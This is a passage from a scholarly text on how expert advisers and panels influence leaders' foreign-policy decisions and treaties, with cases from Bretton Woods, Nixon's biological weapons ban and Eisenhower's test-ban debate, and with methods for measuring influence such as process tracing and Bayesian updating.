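The second possibility is harder to judge. Britain probably had to reach some agreement with Washington. The Foreign Office warned in 1942 that the Dominions, the Empire's self-governing members, would resist a closed imperial trading area. Ikenberry accepts that American power and interests explain why the postwar economy was open. But the State Department's free-trade plan or the bankers' agreements would also have suited America's interest in open markets, so American power alone does not explain why a plan that protected full employment prevailed over them.

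### Who decides that a question is technical

Haas describes the settlement as a limiting case in which agreement was reached only on matters outside politics. This fits the contrast between the trade talks and the monetary talks, but it does not explain how money came to be outside politics. The size of the credits affected how much Britain could import after the war and how much the United States might have to finance, and these were not just technical matters. Ikenberry argues that the plan succeeded because it met politicians' needs, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the subject lay outside politics.

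Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, studied the scientists who advise American regulatory agencies in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She argues that scientists, officials and interested parties negotiate where the line between scientific and political questions falls. Those who get a question classified as scientific gain authority over the answer. For example, how many rats develop tumours at a given dose seems a question for scientists, and how much risk the public should bear seems one for politicians. Somebody also has to choose a safety margin for applying the rat results to people, and either group can claim that choice.

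Participants in a negotiation may bargain over which questions to leave to experts, which complicates any claim that experts caused an outcome. A historian who credits experts with a treaty's technical clauses and politicians with the rest takes that division for granted. If a minister decided to leave a question to experts, that decision is part of the cause of whatever they achieved. If the experts persuaded the minister to do so, they had influence that comparing their recommendations with the treaty would not reveal. Both probably happened at Bretton Woods, since Morgenthau commissioned the American plan and White wanted the experts to agree before the politicians joined in.

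Jasanoff's argument narrows what a researcher can claim about influence, though influence can still be established. The defensible claim about 1944 is that, once the two treasuries had taken charge of the talks, the economists' shared ideas made an agreement easier to reach and gave it a more managed form than the State Department wanted. The sceptics better explain the three disputed points, on which the economists divided largely by country and the creditor mostly prevailed. Expert advice therefore seems most able to influence a settlement when several different agreements would suit the stronger state. Keynes's proposed credits did not suit the United States, because it would have had to finance most of them and Congress was unlikely to agree.

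## The view that access to the leader decides

A third group of scholars explains influence by whom leaders listen to, rather than by what leaders do not know, as Haas does, or by what they want, as the sceptics do. On their view, the same advice can succeed or fail depending on who delivers it, which channel it goes through and which rivals argue against it. The political scientist Stephen Krasner wrote in 1972 that the most important channel for action in the American government is the president's ear, in a passage quoted in Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022).

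Krasner added that presidents have a major role in choosing who advises them, which is the main difficulty for this view. If presidents listen only to people who already agree with them, access reflects agreement and has no effect of its own. Good evidence for the view therefore has to come from cases where leaders heard advice they were not already inclined to take, or where the same advice reached leaders by different routes.

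### George's neutral manager

Alexander George, an American political scientist, treated access to the leader as a problem of organization. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that officials who favour different policies should argue their cases in a structured, balanced debate before the president decides, a system he called multiple advocacy. Agencies already compete for a president's attention, but without rules the best-staffed agency may win because the others are badly prepared or absent.

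George wanted the president's special assistant for national security to manage the contest. If no agency would defend a serious option, the manager would find someone who would, from outside the government if necessary. If one side lacked staff or information, the manager would supply them. The manager would also watch for malfunctions in the process, such as advisers settling their differences in private and bringing the president a single recommendation, or the president coming to depend on one source of information. George identified nine such malfunctions in American decisions about commitments, intervention and escalation.

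The manager is supposed to have no policy to promote, so George argued that the same person should not also be the president's adviser or public spokesman. This separation has been hard to maintain. *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (Moens, 1990) describes how Jimmy Carter's assistant, Zbigniew Brzezinski, moved from broker to advocate over several decisions, including the American position in the arms talks of early 1977. An assistant who sees the president every day has many chances to promote a policy, and one who never promotes one may lack the standing to make powerful secretaries share their information.

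Elizabeth Saunders objects in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that George neglected the politics around advisers. His scheme requires that no participant be far more powerful than the rest, but a defence secretary with allies in Congress has much more power than a visiting biologist. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later review of the research, describes presidents as caught between too much conformity and destructive conflict among their advisers. A panel of outside experts can reduce the conformity, but only if someone gives it time to speak and makes the agencies answer it.

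### Who is in the room

Robert Schub studied what advisers from different agencies told presidents. He collected 5,404 memoranda sent to the president and remarks made in meetings the president attended. They came from 176 people and covered 61 Cold War crises, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's. Schub trained a program to classify the texts by whether they concerned an adversary's armed forces or its politics, such as the government's hold on power or its willingness to go on fighting. He measured uncertainty by counting words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable", and he judged by hand whether the State Department or the Pentagon's civilians urged the more aggressive policy.

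State Department officials talked more about politics than the military agencies did. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, State scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is the most political, while the military agencies averaged 0.35. State officials also expressed about 12 per cent more uncertainty than other advisers across the crises. But they were not consistently more peaceful. State officials and Pentagon civilians took much the same position in nearly half the crises, while Pentagon civilians were more aggressive in 30 per cent and State officials in 25 per cent.

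A leader who leaves an agency out loses a kind of information that the remaining advisers may not realize is missing, so access matters for a reason that has little to do with persuasion. In Schub's example, George W. Bush heard little before the 2003 Iraq War from the officials best equipped to judge Iraqi politics. His forces defeated the Iraqi army quickly, but the country's sectarian divisions and weak institutions then surprised Bush.

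Schub and three colleagues then asked whether advisers' views affect what presidents decide, in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023). They used records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They needed to estimate how hawkish each of the 1,134 speakers was, meaning how ready to favour force, without inferring it from the decisions they wanted to explain. So they used a survey of American foreign policy elites to work out how traits such as party, education and military service predicted hawkish answers, and applied the result to the speakers' biographies.

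The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, such as threats or military deployments, and 248 were cooperative. Presidents made more conflictual decisions when hawkish advisers spoke more. The expected number was more than three times as high with the most hawkish mix of speakers as with the most dovish. The president's own hawkishness had no clear relationship with the decisions, but a sample of eight presidents is too small to reveal much about its effect.

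Some of the findings address Krasner's difficulty. If presidents hired people like themselves, advisers within one administration would resemble one another, but advisers' hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them. The presidents also seem to have wanted advice. In a sample of 270 meetings, they asked for information or opinions in about a third of their remarks, and someone openly disagreed in 64 per cent of the meetings.

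But these studies compare people who all had access already, so they cannot show what an outsider would gain from it. Jost and colleagues also do not separate advisers who changed a president's mind from advisers who gave him a view when he had none. And some of Schub's own work counts against the idea that personal ties bring influence. *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, FIU's summary of one of his talks, reports that experience and social connections gave advisers no extra influence, while hawkish messages received more deference.

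Saunders examines how a leader's own experience affects advisers by comparing the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, in which many of the same experienced officials served two presidents. George H. W. Bush had run the Central Intelligence Agency and spent eight years as vice president, while his son George W. Bush had been governor of Texas. Saunders argues that an experienced leader knows what to ask and notices what is missing, and that advisers prepare more carefully because they expect this. In her account, an inexperienced leader monitors advisers less well and is more drawn to policies that appear certain. If so, specialists who report their doubts may have the least influence on inexperienced leaders, who need them most.

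Jost and colleagues tested whether a gap in experience between leader and advisers changed the effect of advisers' hawkishness, and found that it did not. This weakens the idea that inexperienced presidents are generally easier for advisers to sway, but it does not contradict Saunders's account of the Iraq wars, which concerns how well presidents checked their advisers' plans.

### Commissions with no private channel

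National security commissions are closer to advisory panels than a president's cabinet is, and Jordan Tama has studied more than 50 of them. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama (2012) expects commissions to have more effect when they respond to a crisis, when the executive branch creates them, and when their task is narrow. He tested this with a database of commissions, case studies, and more than 200 interviews.

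The second condition fits the access view, because a president or cabinet secretary who sets up a commission has at least asked for its advice. But in *A Theory of Commission Influence*, Tama (2012) argues that a commission's political credibility helps it overcome obstacles to reform in Congress and the White House. When members of both parties publicly agree on a plan, politicians who disagree with each other can unite behind it. Such a commission can succeed even if none of its members advises the president privately. The Wilson Quarterly reports that more than two-thirds of the panels Tama studied were unanimous.

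Timing can also matter more than access. In January 2001 a commission on national security warned of a direct attack on American soil within 25 years. As Tama (2011) recounts in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, the new Bush administration largely ignored the warning until the attacks of 11 September. The commission had also proposed a homeland security agency, and in 2002 Congress created a department along similar lines. The president and the advice were the same before and after the attacks, and the commission had not gained better access.

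These findings apply only partly to treaties. A domestic reform needs the support of a president, an agency and sometimes Congress. A treaty also needs the agreement of a foreign government, which has no reason to care that an American commission was bipartisan. Bipartisan credibility should help most at the last of the five steps, when the Senate votes on ratification.

The studies of presidential meetings cover the early steps better, but a crisis lasts days or weeks and an arms control negotiation can last years. Schub limits his finding about agencies' policy positions to crises. Over several years an agency has time to defend a weapon or a budget, so its interests may shape its advice more than in a crisis, when a president is watching closely. Jost and colleagues count decisions to seek talks as cooperative, but they measure only the president's decision, not whether an adversary agreed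 to anything.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 is probably the best case for the access view. By then the United States had been developing weapons to spread diseases such as anthrax for a quarter of a century. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, had been trying to end the programme since he worked on the subject as a government consultant in 1963. Some 5,000 scientists signed a petition he helped organize against chemical and biological weapons. The organizers delivered it to Lyndon Johnson's White House in 1967, but Johnson did not change the policy.

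Meselson had a better route to the president under Nixon because he knew Henry Kissinger, the new national security adviser, from Harvard. He sent Kissinger papers on the subject during 1969. This route was unusually valuable because Nixon preferred to make foreign policy with Kissinger and a small staff. In a dissertation on how leaders treat their bureaucracies, Tallo explains that Nixon kept the agencies at a distance because he feared they would sabotage his policies.

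The official review nevertheless began at the Pentagon, when Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked Kissinger in April 1969 for a study of chemical and biological weapons. Members of Congress had criticized the weapons, and thousands of sheep had died the year before near an Army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May. The State Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office took part.

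A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, the standing group from Eisenhower's time, studied the question over the summer. It advised the government to give up offensive biological weapons and keep only defensive research. The agencies' joint paper listed options with arguments for and against each, and Nixon discussed them with the National Security Council on 18 November. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive option. A week later Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, limit its research to defence and destroy its stocks.

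This was close to multiple advocacy, except that Kissinger, who managed the process, also advised Nixon on what to choose. The scientists had two routes to the president, Meselson's papers and the committee's panel, and both led to the same policy.

Nixon's announcement left open whether the ban covered toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Toxins do not reproduce or spread from person to person, so the Army could classify them as chemicals and go on making them from bacteria. Meselson wrote to Kissinger's staff about this as well, arguing that foreign governments would find it hard to believe the United States had given up germ weapons if it kept growing dangerous bacteria in large quantities to extract their poisons. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, once more against the wishes of the Joint Chiefs.

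The international treaty had a separate origin in a draft ban on biological weapons that Britain presented in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time but dropped the demand in 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. Nixon's decision allowed the United States to support the British proposal, so the scientists contributed to the convention indirectly, through their influence on that decision.

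### Was it an easy weapon to give up?

The rival explanation is that Nixon gave up something his government barely wanted. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, depend on the wind and may infect the side that releases them. The United States also had nuclear weapons with which to deter or answer an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president reasoning that he would never use germs and would respond with nuclear weapons if an enemy did. Renouncing germ weapons also let an unpopular wartime president appear committed to peace at little sacrifice.

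Much of this is convincing, but some in the military thought the weapons were useful. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that an aircraft could spread an agent over a very large area, and the Joint Chiefs resisted renunciation. They resisted less than they would have if they were losing a missile, which suggests that they valued the weapons, but not highly.

The rival explanation also overlaps with the scientists' own argument. Meselson argued that biological weapons added little to American power, and that developing them could show weaker countries how to threaten a superpower cheaply. If scientists helped persuade civilian officials that the weapons were not worth having, then the officials' low opinion of the weapons was partly a result of the advice.

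On 2 June 1969, five days after Kissinger ordered the biological weapons review, the arms control specialists George Rathjens and Jack Ruina sent him a memorandum proposing to stop testing missiles with several warheads that could strike separate targets. Herken reprints it in the book that contains *A Vested Interest in This Field*. Rathjens and Ruina were respected technical experts, and they reached the same official as Meselson. But the Pentagon wanted these missiles, and the administration kept testing them and began deploying them in 1970. The arms agreements of 1972 did not ban them.

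So a channel to Kissinger was not enough when the military strongly wanted the weapon. On biological weapons, the channel probably made a modest difference. Nixon would probably have restricted the programme anyway, because Laird was questioning it, Congress was hostile to it and Britain was proposing a treaty. He could have kept offensive research or toxin production, as the Joint Chiefs wished, but the scientists helped persuade him to choose a more complete ban. That meets the test of influence, though they probably changed only how far the restrictions went.

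### The end of the committee

The same committee had much less success with Nixon on other subjects. In March 1969 he announced the Safeguard missile defence system. While he was asking Congress to fund it, several former presidential science advisers and past or present members of the committee opposed missile defence in public and told senators that the system would not work. That August the Senate preserved the programme by the narrowest possible margin.

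The supersonic airliner caused a more direct breach. In early 1969 Richard Garwin, a physicist and committee member, led a panel that advised the government to stop funding the aircraft. Nixon continued the project, and the White House did not publish the panel's report. Garwin testified against the airliner before Congress in 1970, and Congress ended funding for the project the following year.

In January 1973, after his re-election, Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members and appointed no successors. He also abolished the White House science office. Many scientists saw this as punishment for the public dissent, which probably did contribute. But Nixon was also cutting the number of White House offices and distrusted universities, where opposition to the Vietnam War was strong, so he might have closed the committee even if its members had kept quiet.

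Nixon rejected Garwin's recommendation on the airliner, but Congress accepted it, and his testimony was one of several influences. This counts against the view that advice matters only when the leader listens. But although Congress can stop a domestic project by refusing to pay for it, it can't negotiate in the president's place. Experts whom a president ignores can therefore help to block a weapon or defeat a treaty, but it is much harder for them to bring about an agreement he does not want.

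In *The Role of Advisors*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues list political pressure as one way advisers exert influence, alongside giving counsel and controlling the agenda. Panel members who use pressure may lose their chance to give counsel, and their colleagues can lose it too. The members who worked on biological weapons sat on the same committee as those who embarrassed Nixon over the airliner, and after 1973 none of them had a committee through which to reach him.

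Advisers' silence also has a drawback, because a president who rejects their advice can still cite the committee as evidence that he consulted scientists, and its members cannot reveal that he rejected it.

Meselson was freer than the committee's members because he held no White House post. He could campaign in public and still write to Kissinger, who knew him and could ignore his letters without consequence. Few experts have a former colleague in that position. A temporary commission also avoids part of the problem, because it dissolves after publishing its report and has no future access to protect. But it then has no one in the White House when the agencies begin to revise its proposals.

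## How access and influence are measured

Claims about who had access to a leader depend on records that office staff kept for other purposes, mostly to manage the leader's schedule or building security. These records are fairly good evidence of contact but much weaker evidence that the contact changed anything, so researchers need other methods to measure influence.

### Records of access

| Record | What it can establish | What it misses |
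|---|---|---|
| Appointment diary | That leader and adviser met, and when | Telephone calls, if staff logged only appointments; papers; what anyone said |
| Visitor log | That an outsider entered the building, and usually whom she came to see | Staff with permanent passes; meetings held elsewhere |
| Attendance list | Who was in the room | Who spoke; what people had settled beforehand |
| Routing list on a memo | Which offices were due to receive the paper | Whether anyone read it; the summary an aide put on top |
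| Leader's marginal notes | That the leader read at least part of the paper | Papers read without a pen; whether a tick meant "agreed" or only "seen" |

For American presidents, the fullest record is the Daily Diary, which covers travel, meetings and telephone calls, according to the National Archives' *Presidential Records*. Counts from it are hard to compare across presidents because the format has changed. Herbert Hoover's staff kept an appointment calendar, while Nixon's diarists logged his activities minute by minute. Ford's staff stopped compiling the diary for several months in 1974, and a compiler did not finish reconstructing the missing part until January 1977.

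The most serious gap in meeting records is advice that passes through an aide. A diary of Wilson's meetings would list Edward House but few of the scholars whose proposals House passed on. Meselson sent his papers on biological weapons to Kissinger, so a historian who counted only meetings with Nixon would conclude that Meselson had no access.

In *The President's Work in 100 Days*, the political scientist Terry Sullivan (2020) uses the diaries of presidents from Eisenhower to George W. Bush to study how they spent their first hundred days. He finds that the people nearest to a president are not consistently the ones who advise him. Presidents now take less advice in formal meetings and more from memoranda they read alone. The staff secretary manages the flow of these memoranda but rarely meets the president, so an official can do much to control what a president reads and barely appear in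 his diary. However, a president's habits in his first hundred days may not last through an arms negotiation, which may take years.

Routing lists also need careful reading. The President's Daily Brief is a highly classified digest of intelligence analysis, and presidents have differed in which officials they allow to see it. Engelsberg Ideas' *The US President's daily dose of intelligence* attributes these differences mainly to each president's style. An official dropped from the list when a new president takes office may have lost favour, or the new president may prefer a shorter list.

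### Counting adopted recommendations

The simplest measure of influence is the adoption rate. Suppose a panel makes ten recommendations for a ceasefire and the government adopts seven, a rate of 70 per cent. The leader's earlier speeches show that she already supported four of the seven. A powerful defence ministry had demanded two more, which leaves only one adoption with no obvious explanation other than the panel's advice.

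The panel may have influenced more than one decision, or none. The leader may have held her four positions weakly and been about to trade one away when the report arrived. The unexplained adoption may have had another cause that left no record. One of the three rejected recommendations may have moved the government halfway, which would count as a failure in a tally of adoptions. A historian should investigate the unexplained adoption first.

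The rate also depends on how the panel's secretary numbered the list. If she had split one adopted recommendation into three, the government would have adopted nine of twelve, and the rate would have risen to 75 per cent with no change in policy. Analysts can reduce this problem by dividing every decision into very specific points. But *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) points out that finer divisions make it harder to find out what each participant wanted on each point.

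### How close the text came to the advice

Another approach is to compare the panel's position with the government's before and after the advice, and with the final text. Schneider and Baltz did something similar for lobbies and 15 European legislative proposals, in work that Dür reviews. They measured how far a lobby stood from the responsible ministry's first position and from the country's final one, and treated the reduction in distance as influence. For a panel the calculation is:

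movement towards the panel = |P − G₀| − |P − G₁|

Here P is the panel's position, G₀ is the government's position before the advice, and G₁ is its position afterwards. Suppose a panel recommends a buffer zone 20 kilometres wide. The government had drafted a zone of 5 kilometres but asks for 15 after reading the report. The distance between the government's position and the panel's falls from 15 kilometres to 5, a movement of 10. The two sides then sign a treaty with a zone of 12 kilometres, which is 8 short of the panel's figure but 7 nearer to it than the original draft.

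This method can detect advice that nobody saw being given, because the result is in the treaty, but it can't identify who caused the change. For example, the government may have widened the zone because its army lost ground that month rather than because of the advice.

The starting position is also uncertain. If the leader would always have accepted 15 kilometres and named 5 as an opening bid, the apparent movement was a bargaining tactic. Ingold, Kammerer and colleagues (2020) warn in *Are responses to official consultations and stakeholder surveys reliable guides* that the positions people state may change once a government has introduced a policy, partly because they want to give acceptable answers. Ministers who are asked afterwards what they had originally wanted may give an answer that fits the treaty.

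Verschuren and Arts proposed comparing participants two at a time. In each pair, the one whose position is closer to the final decision scores a point, and a tie gives each half a point. The researcher then disregards successes that had other causes, such as a powerful ally. The work grows quickly with the number of participants, since ten participants make 45 pairs.

The method also understates the influence of participants with extreme aims. Suppose the other country in the buffer zone talks wanted no zone at all, and would have had to accept 20 kilometres if it had not held out. It reduced the zone by 8 kilometres, but its position is still 12 kilometres from the treaty. The panel's position is only 8 kilometres away, so the method rates the panel as more influential, even if neither government read its report. Dür thinks this flaw may explain an odd result for the 1992 climate convention,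 where the method rated the United States as much less influential than Japan or the European Union.

### Asking who mattered

Researchers can also ask the people involved who had influence. Such reputation surveys are cheap and can in principle cover every route of influence, since officials can take into account even a telephone call that no one logged. But the answers describe what people believe about influence. In *Studying Power*, Scott reports a growing view among researchers that these surveys are evidence only of the respondents' images of power.

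Perceptions of influence can conflict. Dür and a colleague found that campaign groups complained of having little influence over European trade policy and said business had a great deal, while business lobbyists complained of the reverse. Surveying outside specialists does not easily solve this problem, because many of them learned who was influential from earlier studies. If those studies were wrong, the survey will repeat the mistake and seem to confirm it.

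In 1999, Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren combined three kinds of evidence in what they called the EAR instrument: the participants' view of their own influence (ego), the view of other key players (alter), and the researcher's analysis of what happened. In the case of the ceasefire panel, the chairman might say that the panel persuaded the government to accept foreign observers, while a senior diplomat might say that her ministry had planned this all along. The researcher would then look for ministry drafts from before the panel's report. If one of them rejected observers, the chairman's claim would look stronger than the diplomat's, though the government might still have had another reason to change its mind.

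The method is most useful when someone with a reason to deny a claim checks it and accepts it. Agreement between the panel and officials is weaker evidence if they have discussed the events together for years, or if both want to present a treaty as the work of impartial experts. Researchers also have no agreed way to resolve a conflict between the documents and everyone's recollections.

### Following the advice through the documents

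Process tracing tests a causal claim within one case by checking whether each step left the expected evidence. In the earlier example of the shared river, a researcher would look for signs that the hydrologists' report reached the president, that her position changed after she read it, that her delegation received new instructions, and that the other country accepted the new terms.

Dür illustrates the method with Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, and the Single European Act, which set out to complete the European single market. Cowles used three kinds of evidence: the group's access to decision makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of its campaign. All three are consistent with the group having had influence, but also with governments having already wanted a single market and welcomed the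 support of business.

A historian can use Bayes' rule to judge how strongly a piece of evidence indicates whether a panel's advice mattered. The historian starts with the odds that the advice mattered, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the advice mattered than if it did not.

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a panel of hydrologists did or did not change a president's position, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. He then finds a note in which the president tells her foreign minister to drop the demand for a fixed volume of water and follow the panel's report. He estimates a 40 per cent chance of finding such a note if the report changed her mind, and a 5 per cent chance if it did not, since she might cite the report to justify a decision she had already made. The note is eight times as likely if the report changed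 her mind, so the odds become 8 to 1 and the probability is 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

Proof that experts had access to a leader is usually weak evidence that they influenced her. A president who wants advice will probably meet her hydrologists, but so will one who only wants to be photographed with them. If the chance of a meeting is 90 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, a record of the meeting raises the probability that she wanted advice only from 50 to 53 per cent.

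A failed search is also weak evidence. If the historian finds no note, the probability falls from 50 to about 39 per cent, because usually no note would have survived. Dür warns that researchers who apply process tracing too strictly may treat a gap in the archive as proof that nothing happened.

These results depend on the historian's estimates. If he had started with a 10 per cent probability, the same note would have raised it to only 47 per cent. A colleague who thinks presidents often cite reports as cover might put the 5 per cent figure at 20. The note would then be twice as likely with influence as without it, instead of eight times as likely, and would raise a starting probability of 50 per cent to 67 per cent. They disagree about how presidents use reports, which the arithmetic can't settle, but other cases may provide evidence.

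A second document with the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability from 89 per cent to more than 98 per cent, but only if it is independent of the first. A minister's memoir that copies the president's note adds no new evidence. Historians of small panels often face this problem because many accounts come from the same two or three people.

Even when the sequence of events is clear, researchers may disagree about how much influence counts as significant. Dür discusses a case study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The forum defeated the fund and moved decisions to the international level, as it had wanted. The study still judged it not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür objects that a group which achieved its aims should count as highly influential. The same disagreement could easily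 arise over advisory panels, since governments often appoint them to deal with technical questions, and a technical clause may determine whether a treaty can be enforced.

### Comparing across time and between countries

Haas's theory predicts that experts matter most when leaders are uncertain. To measure experts' influence, he recommends comparing countries where they were active with countries where they were not. He also recommends examining policy before, during and after their activity to see when their influence began and whether it lasted. The last step is to identify a credible outcome that the experts ruled out, so that the claim of influence refers to a specific alternative.

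Suppose two neighbouring countries each accept five foreign inspections a year. One appoints an advisory panel and then offers to accept fifteen, while the other, without a panel, offers to accept twelve. If the two were otherwise alike, the panel might account for three of the first country's ten extra inspections, and some shared cause, such as a frightening accident, for the other seven.

Few real pairs of countries are this similar. Governments that appoint panels may already be more willing to change, which would make the panel look effective. The comparison is even less reliable when both countries are negotiating the same treaty, because the second country may have raised its offer in response to the first. In that case, the panel influenced both countries and the calculation understates its effect.

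The period studied also matters, because a study that ends when governments sign an agreement will miss advice that takes ten years to change how officials think. Clark, Mitchell and Cash, in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, first looked for policies that governments would not otherwise have adopted. They then widened the search to changes in who took part, what participants believed and wanted, and how they described the problem. One chapter examines a 1985 climate assessment at Villach, Austria, that transformed the international debate after earlier assessments had failed to. A longer study period captures more of this slow influence, but wars, elections or other advisers are also more likely to have produced the same change in that time.

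Clark and colleagues studied only publicly available assessments and left out technical advice meant for decision makers' private use. Their approach is still useful for small panels, but their results mostly come from a different kind of advice, in which scientists, officials and other interested people may interact for years. They concluded that these interactions explain an assessment's influence more than the published report does. If that is also true of small panels, comparing a panel's report with a treaty will miss much of what the panel did.

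### Errors that favour the experts

Any count based on published histories will overrepresent successful panels and make experts look more influential than they were, because historians write most about panels associated with famous agreements. Those panels leave recorded interviews and anniversary articles, while a panel whose report was ignored may leave only the report.

Advisers who write memoirs have an obvious reason to overstate their influence. Even honest advisers can overstate it, because people tend to remember events as a connected story and interpret them using what they learned later. Leaders usually have reason to understate it, since few want to admit that someone else decided for them. These biases rarely cancel out, because for many panels only the advisers or only the leaders have written an account.

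Secrecy adds to the problem. Sullivan notes that American law limits access to the presidential logs for twelve years after an administration leaves office. Barack Obama left in January 2017, so the logs covering his government's 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran may not open until 2029. Even then, access may be uneven. The George W. Bush Presidential Library lists the diary folders it has released by freedom of information request, so what researchers can read depends partly on what people have asked to see. Until the logs open, the participants' own accounts shape the history.

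Krasner's difficulty, that leaders may give access to experts who already agree with them, can also make experts look influential. Suppose a leader has twenty advisory panels, ten that agree with her plan and ten that disagree. She meets eight of the panels that agree and two that disagree, then carries out her plan unchanged. Her decision matches the advice of eight of the ten panels she met but only two of the ten she didn't.

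| | Panels she met | Panels she did not meet |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with her from the start | 8 | 2 |
| Disagreed with her | 2 | 8 |
| Share whose advice matches her decision | 80% | 20% |

Suppose a decision-maker chooses which panels to meet, and no meeting changes her position. Panels with access can still appear four times as successful as panels without it if she is more likely to meet those that already agree with her. Among panels that disagreed with her beforehand, none succeed, whether or not she meets them. To make that comparison, a real study would need evidence of the decision-maker's position before she chose whom to meet, which historians often lack.

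### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Random assignment removes the problem of leaders choosing advisers who already agree with them. Nobody can assign expert panels to peace talks at random, but economists have run a similar experiment in local government. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether mayors in Brazil would act on research if they were told about it.

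One experiment covered 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor presented studies showing that such letters work, and attendees received a short written summary. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders.

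Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and better educated than the rest. Because comparing them directly with everyone else would have brought back the selection problem, the researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who did not attend. They estimated that attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7 per cent among the uninvited.

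The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Mayors and finance officials gave similar answers when the researchers analysed the two groups separately, which makes it less likely that mayors were saying what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear.

In a related experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. The officials were willing to give up part of a prize draw to learn the results. On average, they changed their beliefs after learning them, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the increase was smaller than Bayes' rule would suggest under the researchers' assumptions.

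These findings count against the strongest sceptical claim, that politicians never change course because of evidence. Hjort and colleagues point out that Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable personal power over policy, as many heads of state do. But reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and politically harmless. They were also presented in a session designed by researchers at well-known universities, at an event run by an organization the mayors trusted. The experiment cannot rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well.

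The experiment tests the steps by which advice reaches a leader, changes her view and becomes her government's policy, but in a setting where resistance is unusually low. A mayor who likes the idea can tell her tax office to start sending letters, while a president who accepts a panel's advice on a border may still have to overcome her army, persuade an enemy and win a vote in parliament. The experiment has no equivalent of a foreign government's consent or of ratification, so the estimate of ten percentage points is a very poor guide to how often a panel's advice would change a settlement.

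## Whether advisers changed presidents' minds on the nuclear test ban

The nuclear test ban is a good case for process tracing because the American government has declassified records of many meetings at which officials argued about it. Until 1957 the scientists who advised Dwight Eisenhower on nuclear weapons opposed a ban. He then brought in scientists who mostly favoured one, and within a year he had offered to stop American tests. The new advisers may have changed his mind or freed him to do what he already wanted.

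In *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, the historian Benjamin Greene argues that Eisenhower strongly wanted a test ban, hoping it would ease the Cold War and slow the arms race, but that his early advisers resisted and sometimes manipulated him. Greene also thinks Eisenhower depended on scientists to decide what course to take. If so, the scientists could have greatly influenced his policy without changing his aims.

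### One channel for scientific advice

By May 1954 Eisenhower was interested in a moratorium on nuclear tests, though the reason he gave was America's image. Earlier that year, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had yielded 15 megatons, nearly twice what the testers expected. Its fallout endangered life over about 5,000 square miles and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. In May, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that accepting a moratorium would put the Russians "on the spot", and complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes these remarks in its introduction to 65 declassified documents.

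Lewis Strauss, a financier and friend of President Eisenhower, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and made the country's nuclear weapons. In *Interview with James Killian* (1986), from War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, Killian, who later became Eisenhower's first science adviser, said that Strauss had been almost the president's only source of scientific advice and had kept doubters away from him. Killian opposed Strauss on testing, which gave him a reason to remember it this way. But Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, describes a meeting that fits Killian's account. In mid-1955 Eisenhower asked Strauss why the country needed more bombs. He then met Strauss and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence and heard only opposition to a ban, including Teller's claim that stopping tests would be "a crime against humanity".

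Strauss was not wholly to blame for this one-sided advice, because Eisenhower knew how to get a second opinion when he wanted one. He had known the physicist Isidor Rabi since his time as president of Columbia University, where Rabi taught. In 1954 he had also asked the Science Advisory Committee, which Harry Truman had created in 1951 within the Office of Defense Mobilization, to study how to prevent a surprise attack.

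### The committee moves into the White House

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Eleven days later Eisenhower met the Science Advisory Committee, chaired by Rabi. Rabi told him that many of his policy questions had a strong scientific component and urged him to appoint a science adviser. Killian, then president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower announced Killian's appointment to the post on 7 November, and by 1 December the old committee had become the President's Science Advisory Committee, which reported directly to Eisenhower.

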